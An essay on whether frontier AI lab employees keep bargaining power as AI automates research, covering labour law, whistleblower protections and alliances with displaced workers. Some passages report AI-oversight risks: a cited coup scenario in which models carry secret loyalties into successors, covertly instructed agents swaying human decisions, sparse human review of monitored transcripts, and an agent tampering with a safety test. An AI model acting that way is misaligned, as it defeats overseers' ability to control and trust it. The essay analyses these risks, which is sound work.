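Even a union that won the ballot would have no automatic right to negotiate about military contracts. When Google refused recognition, it said the unions had asked to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). DeepMind now argues that employees have no right to bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. The unions want a right of refusal in their first collective agreement.

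The law seems to favour Google on this point. Compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and *Statutory Recognition* lists only one addition, a right for the union to be consulted about training. The unions know this. On its campaign page for the wider company, *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite asks staff to support bargaining on the same three subjects.

But an employer and a union may agree to discuss anything, and a recognised union could trade a pay claim for other demands. Suppose the 1,200 employees earn an average of £400,000. A 5% pay rise would cost Google £24 million a year. If letting employees refuse certain projects would cost it £5 million in reassigned work, the union could offer to drop the pay claim in exchange for that right, and both sides might prefer that. Google would have much less reason to trade away a Pentagon contract, because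 the contract matters to its relations with the US government.

An individual right to refuse is therefore a more realistic aim than an end to military work, but it would achieve less. If 50 engineers declined to work on a military system, Google could assign 50 others. The right would obstruct the project only if so many people refused that Google could not find willing, qualified replacements.

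British law protects strike organisers and participants only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions, the allocation of work or union recognition, and if the union has first held a proper ballot and given notice. A strike over the right to refuse tasks might qualify, but one to stop Israel from using Gemini probably would not. Staff who took part in a research strike could also lose their whole salary, because an employer can withhold all pay if it refuses to accept partial work.

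### What American law protects

Most employees of frontier labs work in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities". Under the act, employers may not fire employees for acting together over their pay and conditions, even if they don't belong to a union. The July 2026 petition about layoffs at Google is a clear example of such activity. According to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026), the signers asked Google to offer voluntary departures before any layoffs and to guarantee severance pay, and nearly 100 people rallied outside its headquarters in support.

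Protection is much less certain for a letter about autonomous weapons. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may also campaign on wider political questions that affect them as workers, but that the connection can become too remote for protection. An engineer who objects to being assigned to a weapons project has a better case than one who objects to the company selling AI to the Pentagon at all. The law also generally does not protect employees who occupy the employer's premises, or who keep drawing their salary while refusing part of the job. A research strike in California would therefore be risky for participants.

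The Act also excludes supervisors, defined as people who can use independent judgment, on the employer's behalf, to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other workers, or to effectively recommend such decisions. Job title does not determine who is a supervisor. A "member of technical staff" who writes code alone has protection, but a colleague with the same title who assigns work to three junior researchers and answers for their results may not. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy.

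The employees with the most bargaining power, those a lab would find hardest to replace, often lead teams, so this exclusion leaves many of them unprotected. Mira Murati, the first to sign the 2023 letter, would have had no protection as chief technology officer. She did not need it because the other executives supported her, but a research director who organised colleagues against the chief executive would need it.

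Recognised American unions can bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which is broader than the British list. "Other terms and conditions" might include a right to refuse certain tasks, but probably not the choice of customers or products, because in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) the Supreme Court limited employers' duty to bargain over decisions about the basic direction of the business.

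Whistleblower laws protect individuals who disclose wrongdoing, even if they act alone. The "Right to Warn" signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they cover illegal conduct, while many dangerous uses of AI are still legal. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

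The law is narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as AI helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not to journalists. Whether it could help the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October would depend on what they disclosed and to whom.

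Senate Bill 53 would do little for the people who signed the Pentagon letters. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and the Pentagon's contracts allow any lawful purpose. The bill would protect an engineer who reported that a model could help terrorists make a virus. Employees who thought a lawful military use was wrong could resign or complain together, though it is uncertain whether they would be protected if they complained.

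### Do employees win only when executives already agree?

The record partly supports this suspicion. In November 2023 OpenAI's executives, investors and main partner wanted Altman back, and the staff won. In July 2026 lab executives signed the same letter as their employees, and two companies promptly endorsed it. Google's executives opposed the demands over Nimbus and classified work, and the staff lost both times.

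But Google's executives also opposed the Maven campaign, and they gave way. Employees made OpenAI's president back down in the dispute that Lovely reported, and OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' equity after the threat became public. Agreement at the top clearly helps, because executives who already want what the staff want give up nothing by conceding, but employees can win without it. The companies had to give up little in these cases, and that explains the outcomes better than the executives' opinions do.

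An employer that cares only about money will concede if the demand costs less than the harm it expects from refusing. Suppose that losing 200 researchers would cost a lab $2 billion, and its executives think there is a 1% chance that the researchers will quit if their petition is refused. The expected loss is $20 million, so the executives will give up a $15 million contract but not a $200 million one. If the researchers can convince them that the chance is 50%, the expected loss rises to $1 billion, and the executives will give up the $200 million contract but still refuse a demand that costs $5 billion.

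Union organisers might cite this in reply to the pessimists. In most of these campaigns the employees never threatened to leave, so executives could treat the chance of a mass departure as close to zero. The failure of the Pentagon letters then shows that a petition without a threat could not outweigh pressure from the US government, but it leaves open what would have happened if 500 of Google's AI researchers had given notice.

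One weakness of this reply is that employees may have had good reasons not to threaten to leave. They would have lost unvested shares, they disagreed among themselves, and no rival had offered to hire all of them together, as Microsoft did in 2023. Many of the labs that could have hired them were signing similar contracts. Executives might therefore not have believed a threat, and an employee who saw this would have been sensible to sign a letter and go back to work. The lack of threats may be a sign of weak leverage and not just a failure to use it.

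Eight campaigns and the 2023 letter are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since outsiders rarely know what executives privately wanted. A better test would be a dispute in which management opposed the demand, the demand was expensive, and a large group of researchers had a believable plan to withhold their work. The DeepMind campaign already meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how many of the 1,200 employees vote for the union and how many of those would stop improving Gemini for months without pay.

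## How automating AI research would remove the leverage

A research strike at DeepMind would hurt Google only while Gemini still needed people to improve it. The argument that automation will end this dependence has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of researchers and engineers.
2. A lab can then run without most of its staff.
3. The lab's owners choose to run it that way.
4. When staff threaten to leave, the lab loses little by letting them go.

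Each step could fail even if the earlier ones held. For example, AI might learn to do every research task while the law or the owners' caution kept people in charge.

### How much of the work AI does

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how labs are passing their research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little help. It uses a six-level scale of automation, from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with full autonomy. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At level 4, "AI leads", agents complete most of the task from a general instruction, and people supervise, correct and approve.

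At level 3, a researcher might ask an agent to write a training script but would still read the results and decide what to test next. At level 4, the researcher might ask the agent why a model forgets long instructions and get back a finished investigation.

Anthropic estimated that more than 90% of its AI research and development was at level 3 or above in August 2026. AI led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. People therefore still closely directed about two-thirds of the work.

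Labs also publish similar-sounding figures that measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds up the hours agents run and converts them into eight-hour workdays. Google DeepMind counts merge requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), DeepMind calls a request fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

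| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of the code Anthropic merged (November 2026) | Who wrote each piece of code | Who decided what to build and whether it worked |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development (August 2026) | Work at level 4 | How easily Anthropic could replace the people supervising |
| OpenAI used 5.7 agent workdays per human workday (November 2026) | How long agents ran | How much useful work they did |
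| People steered 88.1% of DeepMind's merge requests (September 2026) | Requests with at least three rounds of human instruction | How much skill the instructions took |

How automated DeepMind's coding appears depends heavily on the measure. AI completed 91.3% of its code changes, but only 11.9% of its merge requests were fully autonomous. A merge request counts as human-steered whether it took three one-line corrections or an engineer rewrote the most important part. OpenAI's ratio, which rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 in November, may instead overstate automation, because ten agents trying the same repair count ten times as much as one agent that succeeds.

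### Why a share of code is not a share of bargaining power

Bargaining power depends on what a lab could still do if its employees left, which none of these figures measures. Suppose a team needs 100 hours for a research project, 60 to write code and 40 to choose experiments and judge the results. If AI does 90% of the coding, the team needs only 46 hours and can complete about twice as many projects. If the team then left, the lab would complete none, because nobody could choose experiments or judge results. The lab would lose about twice as many projects as it would have if the team had left before AI did the coding.

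Suppose AI then learns to choose and judge well enough for the lab to complete 80% as many projects without the team as with it. If the team left, the lab would now lose a fifth of its projects instead of all of them. The team has lost most of its leverage, even though AI still writes 90% of the code, the same share as before.

Labs seemed closer to the first situation in late 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not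 yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In the earlier formula, V had risen and F had probably risen much less, which would have given researchers more bargaining power.

Evidence from Google DeepMind is harder to interpret. In October, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The statements may differ because a company prefers to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview. But Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that assists scientists, so neither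 statement implies that DeepMind could do without its scientists.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes measures that would reveal more about bargaining power, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. A lab that spends $8 billion on chips and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. The share would also rise if the lab bought more chips and kept all its researchers, so a higher share is weak evidence by itself. If a lab cut its research staff by half and its models kept improving at the same rate, that would be much better evidence that it no longer needed most of its researchers.

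### Can AI learn the rest?

AI has improved quickly at the parts of research that are easy to test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later.

Deciding what to investigate is harder to test. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of a next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People probably choose worse than usual at difficult points, so the test may overstate Claude's judgement relative to theirs. The results still suggest that AI could eventually exercise good judgement about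 research.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to finish handing AI research over to AI systems in 2027 or 2028. Companies that raise money on such prospects have a reason to be optimistic. But by its own measurements, OpenAI met its earlier target of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

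Outside experts disagree about what comes next. Newman, Khan and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop, that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others consider it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar division in interviews with 25 researchers, including eleven who worked or had worked at frontier labs and nine academics. Most expected AI to progress from a tool that speeds up research, to a collaborator that handles parts of it, to a system that completes whole research cycles. The interviewees disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

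Lab researchers may be less sceptical because they see better systems before anyone else, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a lab. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, and only 25 of the 182 people approached took part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before AI led even 1% of Anthropic's research, so some participants may since have changed their minds.

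Huxiu gives three reasons to expect limits. Chips and data centres take years to build, the easiest discoveries run out, and there is often no automatic way to check whether a scientific idea is good. The third reason favours employees, because people would still have to judge the ideas. The first doesn't help them, because if a shortage of chips holds back progress, even a lab with brilliant researchers has to wait, and losing them would set it back less.

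### Running a lab with few people

A lab with capable AI might still depend on many people to check the AI's work and decide what it does. Pistillo and colleagues find that labs have handed most of the execution of research to AI and are quickly handing over the reviewing, but that people still make most of the important decisions.

Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Engineers also check results and code as part of their ordinary work, so this does not mean Anthropic can do without human checking. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene at least once.

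Automation could even increase the need for reviewers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may make more errors than people do and also produces far more work to check. The added volume could require more reviewing even if AI made fewer errors per change. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes to a codebase each week and 2% contain a serious fault, so reviewers have 20 faults to find. If AI makes 10,000 changes a week and only 1% are faulty, reviewers have 100 to find.

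Reviewers gain leverage from this only if the lab would rather slow down than manage without them. Chan and colleagues note that a company may skip oversight to save time or money. A company has a strong reason to keep people who can find faults that break a product customers pay for. It may feel much less pressure to find a fault that makes a future model slightly more dangerous to the public. Reviewers would then have little bargaining power with their employer, even if society badly needed them.

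More generally, the remaining people could become more valuable because when AI does most of a job quickly, the work left to people determines how fast the job gets done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who brought more expertise. An expert who once produced one good experiment a week might now produce ten, so the lab would lose ten a week if the expert left.

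OpenAI and Anthropic kept recruiting quickly and paying very well in 2026, which also suggests that labs still need people. In the wider market, job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were rising early in the year, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. Becker, an evaluator interviewed for the article, expected people inside the labs to keep working for a year or perhaps many more, though their work would change.

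This recruitment shows that labs needed people in 2026, but it does not tell us whether they will in 2028. A lab that expected to automate research in two years would still hire researchers now to build the system that would replace them. Pay and headcount for research roles alone would be more informative than company totals, but labs do not seem to publish those figures.

### Why owners might replace their staff

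A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million of AI researchers' pay. OpenAI's own usage gives a rough check on this. In August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $140,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.6 million a year. Agents are therefore not always cheap, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its prices. The cost of these agents also comes on top of the salaries of the researchers they assist.

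Speed may matter more to a lab than cost. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of the work almost instantly. The project now takes about 10 hours, all of them human work. If AI takes over 5 of those hours, the lab doubles its speed, whereas automating 5 hours of the original project would have saved only 5% of the time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. This waiting makes people valuable to a lab, but it also gives the lab a reason to automate their work.

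A professor in the interview study predicted that once humans become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". The evidence doesn't support so categorical a claim, but competition pushes companies in this direction, because a lab that kept slow human checks while its rivals dropped them could fall behind. Stole and Zwiebel's theory implies that lower pay demands would also attract companies to automation.

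Owners could still decide against full automation. OpenAI says its goal is an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision", and admits it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will never fully give up human oversight. Anthropic has considered requiring human approval for certain decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the company has not said which ones.

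If labs keep these promises, some people will stay in charge, but perhaps very few, since a committee of ten can approve every major training run. Several thousand employees would keep their leverage only if their lab still needed several thousand people, and none of the three companies has promised that.

Labs could also remove the leverage without dismissing anyone. A lab might give the important work to AI agents but keep its researchers on full pay, perhaps to stop rivals from hiring them or to avoid bad publicity. An outsider who counted employees would see no change, but the researchers could no longer do much damage by leaving.

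### What a threat to leave would still cost

If the first three steps hold, most employees lose their leverage, but a small group could gain a lot. Suppose a lab with 3,000 technical staff produces 1,000 units of value a year, and AI advances until 100 people can direct nearly all the work. The lab would lose 600 units a year if those 100 people left, but only 20 if the other 2,900 left.

Those 100 could be less powerful than they look, because 2,900 people nearby would have done similar work until recently. If the lab could replace the 100 within a month, it would lose about 50 units from their departure, not 600. Executives would also decide which 100 to keep, and could choose people who seldom object. The group would keep its power only if its members knew things that their former colleagues could not learn quickly.

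The prospect of automation can weaken employees' bargaining power before AI can replace them. If a lab loses 10 units a month during a strike and AI will be ready to take over in a year, the lab can lose at most 120 units. If AI will be ready in three months, the lab can lose at most 30, and managers may prefer to wait out the strike.

A close race could instead make employees' leverage greatest shortly before automation removed it. Pistillo and colleagues quote a prediction from the industry that an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself". A lab that believed this might concede more to avoid a three-month delay just before automation than to avoid a year-long delay earlier. To use this leverage, researchers at one lab would have to strike while its rivals kept working, and before managers thought AI was good enough to replace them.

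Employees who refused only part of the work would do less damage, because a lab can move its chips to other projects. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. In one week, the computing it assigned to certain experiments on those models fell by 59.2%, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Managers could respond to a research strike similarly, by giving the chips to AI agents or to colleagues willing to work.

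Employees would also have worse outside options, and any shares they still owned would give them little control. In the most extreme scenario Anthropic has described, only computing power limits the pace of AI progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Withholding chips would then be a far more serious threat than withholding labour.

A company could probably never ignore the threat of a mass resignation without some risk, because the resignation could alarm customers and regulators even if research continued without interruption. But this pressure works only if outsiders care about the resignation, so the employees would depend on other people's power.

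### Which roles lose leverage first

OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January 2026 its research agents worked mainly on code. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

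Engineers who mostly implement other people's designs and people who help colleagues fix broken experiments are therefore likely to lose leverage first. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for help with experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Junior researchers may be next, since they do many of the well-defined tasks that OpenAI's automated "intern" can now handle. But if labs stop training juniors, they will have fewer experienced people to choose from later, which would help current senior staff.

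Researchers who choose which questions to pursue will probably keep their leverage longer. But in one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a person was setting the overall direction. A lab may need far fewer people to set directions than to design experiments.

AI will probably take over decisions to start an expensive training run or release a model last. Pistillo and colleagues note that these decisions belong to senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. Employees direct their demands at most of these people, so the last people with leverage may not use it on other employees' behalf. Their approval could also become a formality if they defer to AI advice. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people used AI agents that had secretly been told to promote one option, and they chose that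 option 86% of the time.

People do not always lose power in the order in which AI takes over their tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the company's median researcher was generating 56 times as much output with its Codex agent as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. These multiples depend heavily on how much each department used agents at the start. Support staff had little leverage to lose, because the company could already replace them.

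Safety researchers may keep their jobs for a long time, because progress in safety is hard to measure and therefore hard to automate. But a lab can usually train its next model without them, at least for a while, so their skills give them less leverage than one might expect. Much of their influence depends on colleagues who build the models and would object if the company ignored safety. If AI replaced those colleagues first, safety researchers would lose that support.

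The comparison with Ford's assembly lines suggests that infrastructure engineers could gain power. But OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, so these engineers may lose their leverage fairly early.

### Fewer people who can refuse or report

Employees can restrain a company's leaders without bargaining, because the leaders need their cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies this idea to seizures of political power. It argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Leaders who could replace these people with AI that obeyed only them would no longer need to persuade anyone.

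The report describes how this could begin at a lab. A company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers argue that this would reduce productivity. Once the engineers are gone, the chief executive could tell the system to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, so that they appear to serve the public while favouring him or her. Those models could pass the loyalties to their successors, and eventually to military systems. A human team doing this work would have had many chances to notice and object.

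The chance that someone exposes such a plan depends heavily on how many people see evidence of it. A single person can expose a secret, whereas employees usually have to act together to win a concession by threatening to leave. Suppose 200 employees would see the evidence and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. If only five people would see it, the chance is about 10%, and lower still if the chief executive has picked those five for their loyalty.

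A smaller staff could also make a lab easier for outsiders to control. A government that wanted to take over a lab in 2026 would need to keep thousands of specialists working, and many of them might refuse. If a few people and many AI agents ran the lab, the government could pressure those few people. The concentration of power might therefore harm even the executives who seemed to benefit from it at first.

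Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The dangers interviewees raised most often included concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view.

One objection is that employees have not always been a reliable check. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him. People may also stay silent out of loyalty or fear, or because they expect to become rich. The 2% in the example is a guess, and the actual share could be much lower at a company with a strong shared purpose.

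AI could also provide new checks. Agents leave detailed logs, which Chan and colleagues think could make their work easier to audit than human work. A lab could have some agents inspect others' work, and Forethought recommends training research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties. These measures could work better than relying on nervous employees, but leaders who control the training might be able to weaken them. Forethought therefore recommends that several independent groups test the models and that security measures apply to senior executives too.

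The danger also depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, when Forethought was writing. Labs could come to need their staff much less while their leaders still lacked the power to seize a country. Even then, fewer people would be able to stop an ordinary abuse, such as hiding a dangerous test result before a profitable release.

### What insiders know

People who lose their leverage as workers can still put pressure on a company by revealing things it would rather keep private, and they don't have to be hard to replace to do so. Kokotajlo had already resigned when the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements became public, so he had no labour left to withhold, but he and other former employees knew what the company had asked them to sign. Liguori likewise put pressure on DeepMind by publishing her contract as she left.

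Employees' influence may grow for a time as AI research becomes more secretive. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interview study expected companies or governments to reserve more of their most capable research systems for internal use. If outsiders cannot test a model, they depend on insiders to learn what it can do. "Pacing the Frontier" attracted attention partly because its signers had seen the systems they were warning about.

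Knowledge is also easier to use than labour in some ways. A former employee can inform a regulator years after leaving, unless the law or a contract forbids it, and the company cannot reduce the damage by hiring a replacement. But the regulator has to be willing to act, and information about a legal practice that customers like may change nothing.

Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. A researcher who left in 2026 could describe how the lab trained its models that year but might know little about those it was training in 2028. By then, rivals would pay less for the researcher's technical knowledge, and regulators would find it harder to rely on their testimony.

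Employees who stay could also know less about the research. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to recognise errors. An employee who reads 50 transcripts out of tens of millions might find evidence that an agent tampered with a safety test. But to persuade a regulator, they would also have to explain how often this happened and whether anyone ordered it, and they might have to ask other agents to find out.

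## Would AI employees side with displaced workers?

If AI takes over AI research, lab employees will face the same problem as the translators, programmers and office staff it displaced before them. This gives them a reason to help displaced workers (people who lose jobs or earnings because AI does their work), and for now they have the leverage to do it. But many lab employees also own shares that may rise in value as AI replaces more people.

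### What would count as an alliance

In an alliance, each side risks or gives up something to support the other's demand. For example, researchers might stop improving a model until their lab pays into a fund for laid-off call-centre staff. In return, the call-centre workers' union might campaign for the researchers' right to refuse military work. The researchers would risk their pay, and the union would spend money it could have used to fight for its own members' wages.

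An engineer who tells a pollster that laid-off workers deserve help is not yet an ally, because expressing sympathy requires no sacrifice. Charity does require a sacrifice, but the recipients give nothing back and usually have no say in how the giver spends the money. A common opponent isn't enough to make two groups allies either. If Google's researchers fight the company over Pentagon contracts while its sales staff fight it over layoffs, either group can settle and leave the other to carry on alone.

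For AI employees and displaced workers to form an alliance, their interests have to overlap enough that neither group would be harmed much by what the other wants. They also need enough contact to understand and trust each other. Each group needs an organisation that can make promises and keep them, because even a thousand signatures on a petition don't commit anyone to strike for another group next year. Both groups must also have something to offer at the same time.

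Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. In a poll of 1,250 American workers described by a sociologist in Fortune (2026), about 3% had lost a job to AI by early August. A poll of workers may miss people who have not found another job, but the displaced group was evidently still small. The votes and public support that displaced people can offer will count for more as their numbers grow, but lab employees' leverage will probably shrink over the same years.

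Researchers could start earlier by working with people who fear displacement but haven't yet been displaced. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 people in late 2025, and 64% feared job loss from AI. This was the most common fear about AI in every American state. Some of these people already belong to unions with staff, dues and lawyers.

AI employees and displaced workers would also have to agree on a demand that a lab can meet. Most displaced workers will have worked for a lab's customers, so the lab cannot give them their jobs back or set their severance pay. It could pay into a fund for displaced workers, publish what it knows about where its models replace people, or stop lobbying against taxes on AI. Few companies appear to pay into such funds. In a 2026 survey by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, 13% of corporate leaders said their company contributed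 to an industry-wide one, while 27% said it gave advance notice of layoffs caused by AI.

Suppose a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion faces a demand to pay 1% of one year's revenue, or $500 million, into a fund. In the earlier example, executives saw a 50% chance of losing 200 researchers and so expected to lose $1 billion. They would pay $500 million to avoid that loss, but they might refuse to pay it every year, because two years of payments would equal the expected loss.

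### Why they might take part

Lab employees expect AI to take over their work sooner than most people expect it to take over theirs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of surveyed Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of four-fifths or more of their present work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

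In August 2026, 1,334 Anthropic employees from all departments, about a quarter of the company's workforce, answered the survey. On average, they thought AI would be able to do the work that takes up 75% of their working hours by 2030, compared with 28% among employed American adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. They expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while the public expected 8% (DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026)).

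These employees therefore know what may be coming, for themselves and for others. But the questions covered AI's abilities, how quickly people would adopt it, how much time it would save and whether people who lost jobs would find new ones. The answers are little evidence of what staff would give up to help anyone. An employee can also believe that AI could do 80% of their work and still expect to keep a well-paid job directing it.

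Some people at the labs worry about who will get rich from AI. Fore quotes Amodei's warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Amodei compares the AI boom with the Gilded Age of the late 19th century, when John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 2% of American output.

Employees at Meta, Google and Microsoft have also become more interested in unions because of layoffs, insecurity and surveillance at work, according to Steinhorn. A DeepMind employee told her that some people at Anthropic support the idea of organising, partly because they worry about how the company's governance concentrates power, even though staff there are unusually loyal to their chief executive. This account of Anthropic is second-hand and comes from someone at a rival lab.

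Earlier campaigns by tech employees took ideas from much poorer workers. The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* quotes Stephanie Parker, an organiser of the 2018 Google walkout, who found it "deeply inspiring" to see cafeteria workers and security guards demand benefits and respect. A leader of the campaign against Project Maven cited striking teachers.

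### Why they might stay out

Helping displaced workers could cost lab employees a lot of money. If a permanent levy to support those workers reduced Anthropic's value by 2%, an employee with the average holding of $44 million would lose $880,000. That employee might still support the levy, but would lose far more from it than a typical supporter outside the labs.

Most lab employees also have little contact with the people AI is likely to displace. A researcher in San Francisco who earns a million dollars a year probably has few friends who process insurance claims in Ohio. The claims processor has reason to distrust the researcher, whose work may eliminate the processor's job. The processor might also want insurers to use less AI, which would reduce the lab's sales, while the researcher might prefer to let AI do the work and compensate the people it replaces.

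Many insiders fear other dangers from AI more than job loss. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race to build self-improving AI. Asked whether mass unemployment was more pressing, he replied that "unemployment would be a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Employees who believe this have a good reason to use their limited leverage to slow AI down. A slower pace would also delay job losses, but because protecting jobs would not be their aim, they might settle for safety measures that did nothing for workers.

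Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that "I would burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. This is some evidence that not every employee will put their shares first, although Thomas gave up nothing by writing it. But Thomas would personally benefit from a better chance of survival, whereas employees who gave up their shares so that strangers could keep their salaries would be doing it for other people.

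An employer can also pay one group in an alliance to abandon the other. According to Lovely, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised their and their staff's pay and stock awards, and they stayed. If a lab's researchers went on strike for a displaced workers' fund, the lab could similarly offer them a bonus that cost less than the fund.

### What their letters have asked for

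None of the major letters or union campaigns at frontier labs has made protecting jobs in the wider economy its main demand. Staff have mostly campaigned about military contracts, safety, whistleblowing and OpenAI's nonprofit. "Pacing the Frontier" would help workers only indirectly, if it led governments to slow AI down.

Two campaigns came closer to siding with displaced workers. The 4,500 Google petitioners of July 2026 wanted protection from layoffs, but for themselves and their colleagues. The anonymous Amazon letter of 2025 warned about AI's effect on jobs and asked for groups of ordinary employees to have a say in AI-related layoffs, but these were layoffs at Amazon, which is better known for cloud computing than for frontier models.

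This record doesn't prove that lab employees are indifferent to displaced workers. Employees usually protest decisions their own employer has just made, such as signing a contract with the Pentagon. If 50,000 accountants lose their jobs to AI, it will be through many separate decisions their employers make over several years, and the lab that sold those employers the AI may never learn the total.

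### What people in technology think

The most detailed evidence on how people in technology view workers comes from founders and chief executives. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a survey that drew 691 responses from 4,245 of them approached in February 2017. Among the American respondents, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the general public.

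Broockman and colleagues also asked people to choose between four combinations of policies. Sixty per cent of the founders chose light regulation of business together with taxes on the wealthy to pay for social programmes. No other group in the study, including party donors and millionaires in the general public, had a majority for this combination.

The founders' business interests don't fully explain these views. They were almost as keen to weaken public-sector unions (72%) as private-sector ones (76%), although public-sector unions have little effect on technology companies. In a 2018 survey, computer science students at Stanford also supported regulation less than other college-educated Democrats did, and the difference was larger than among biology students. People may therefore hold some of these views before they enter the industry.

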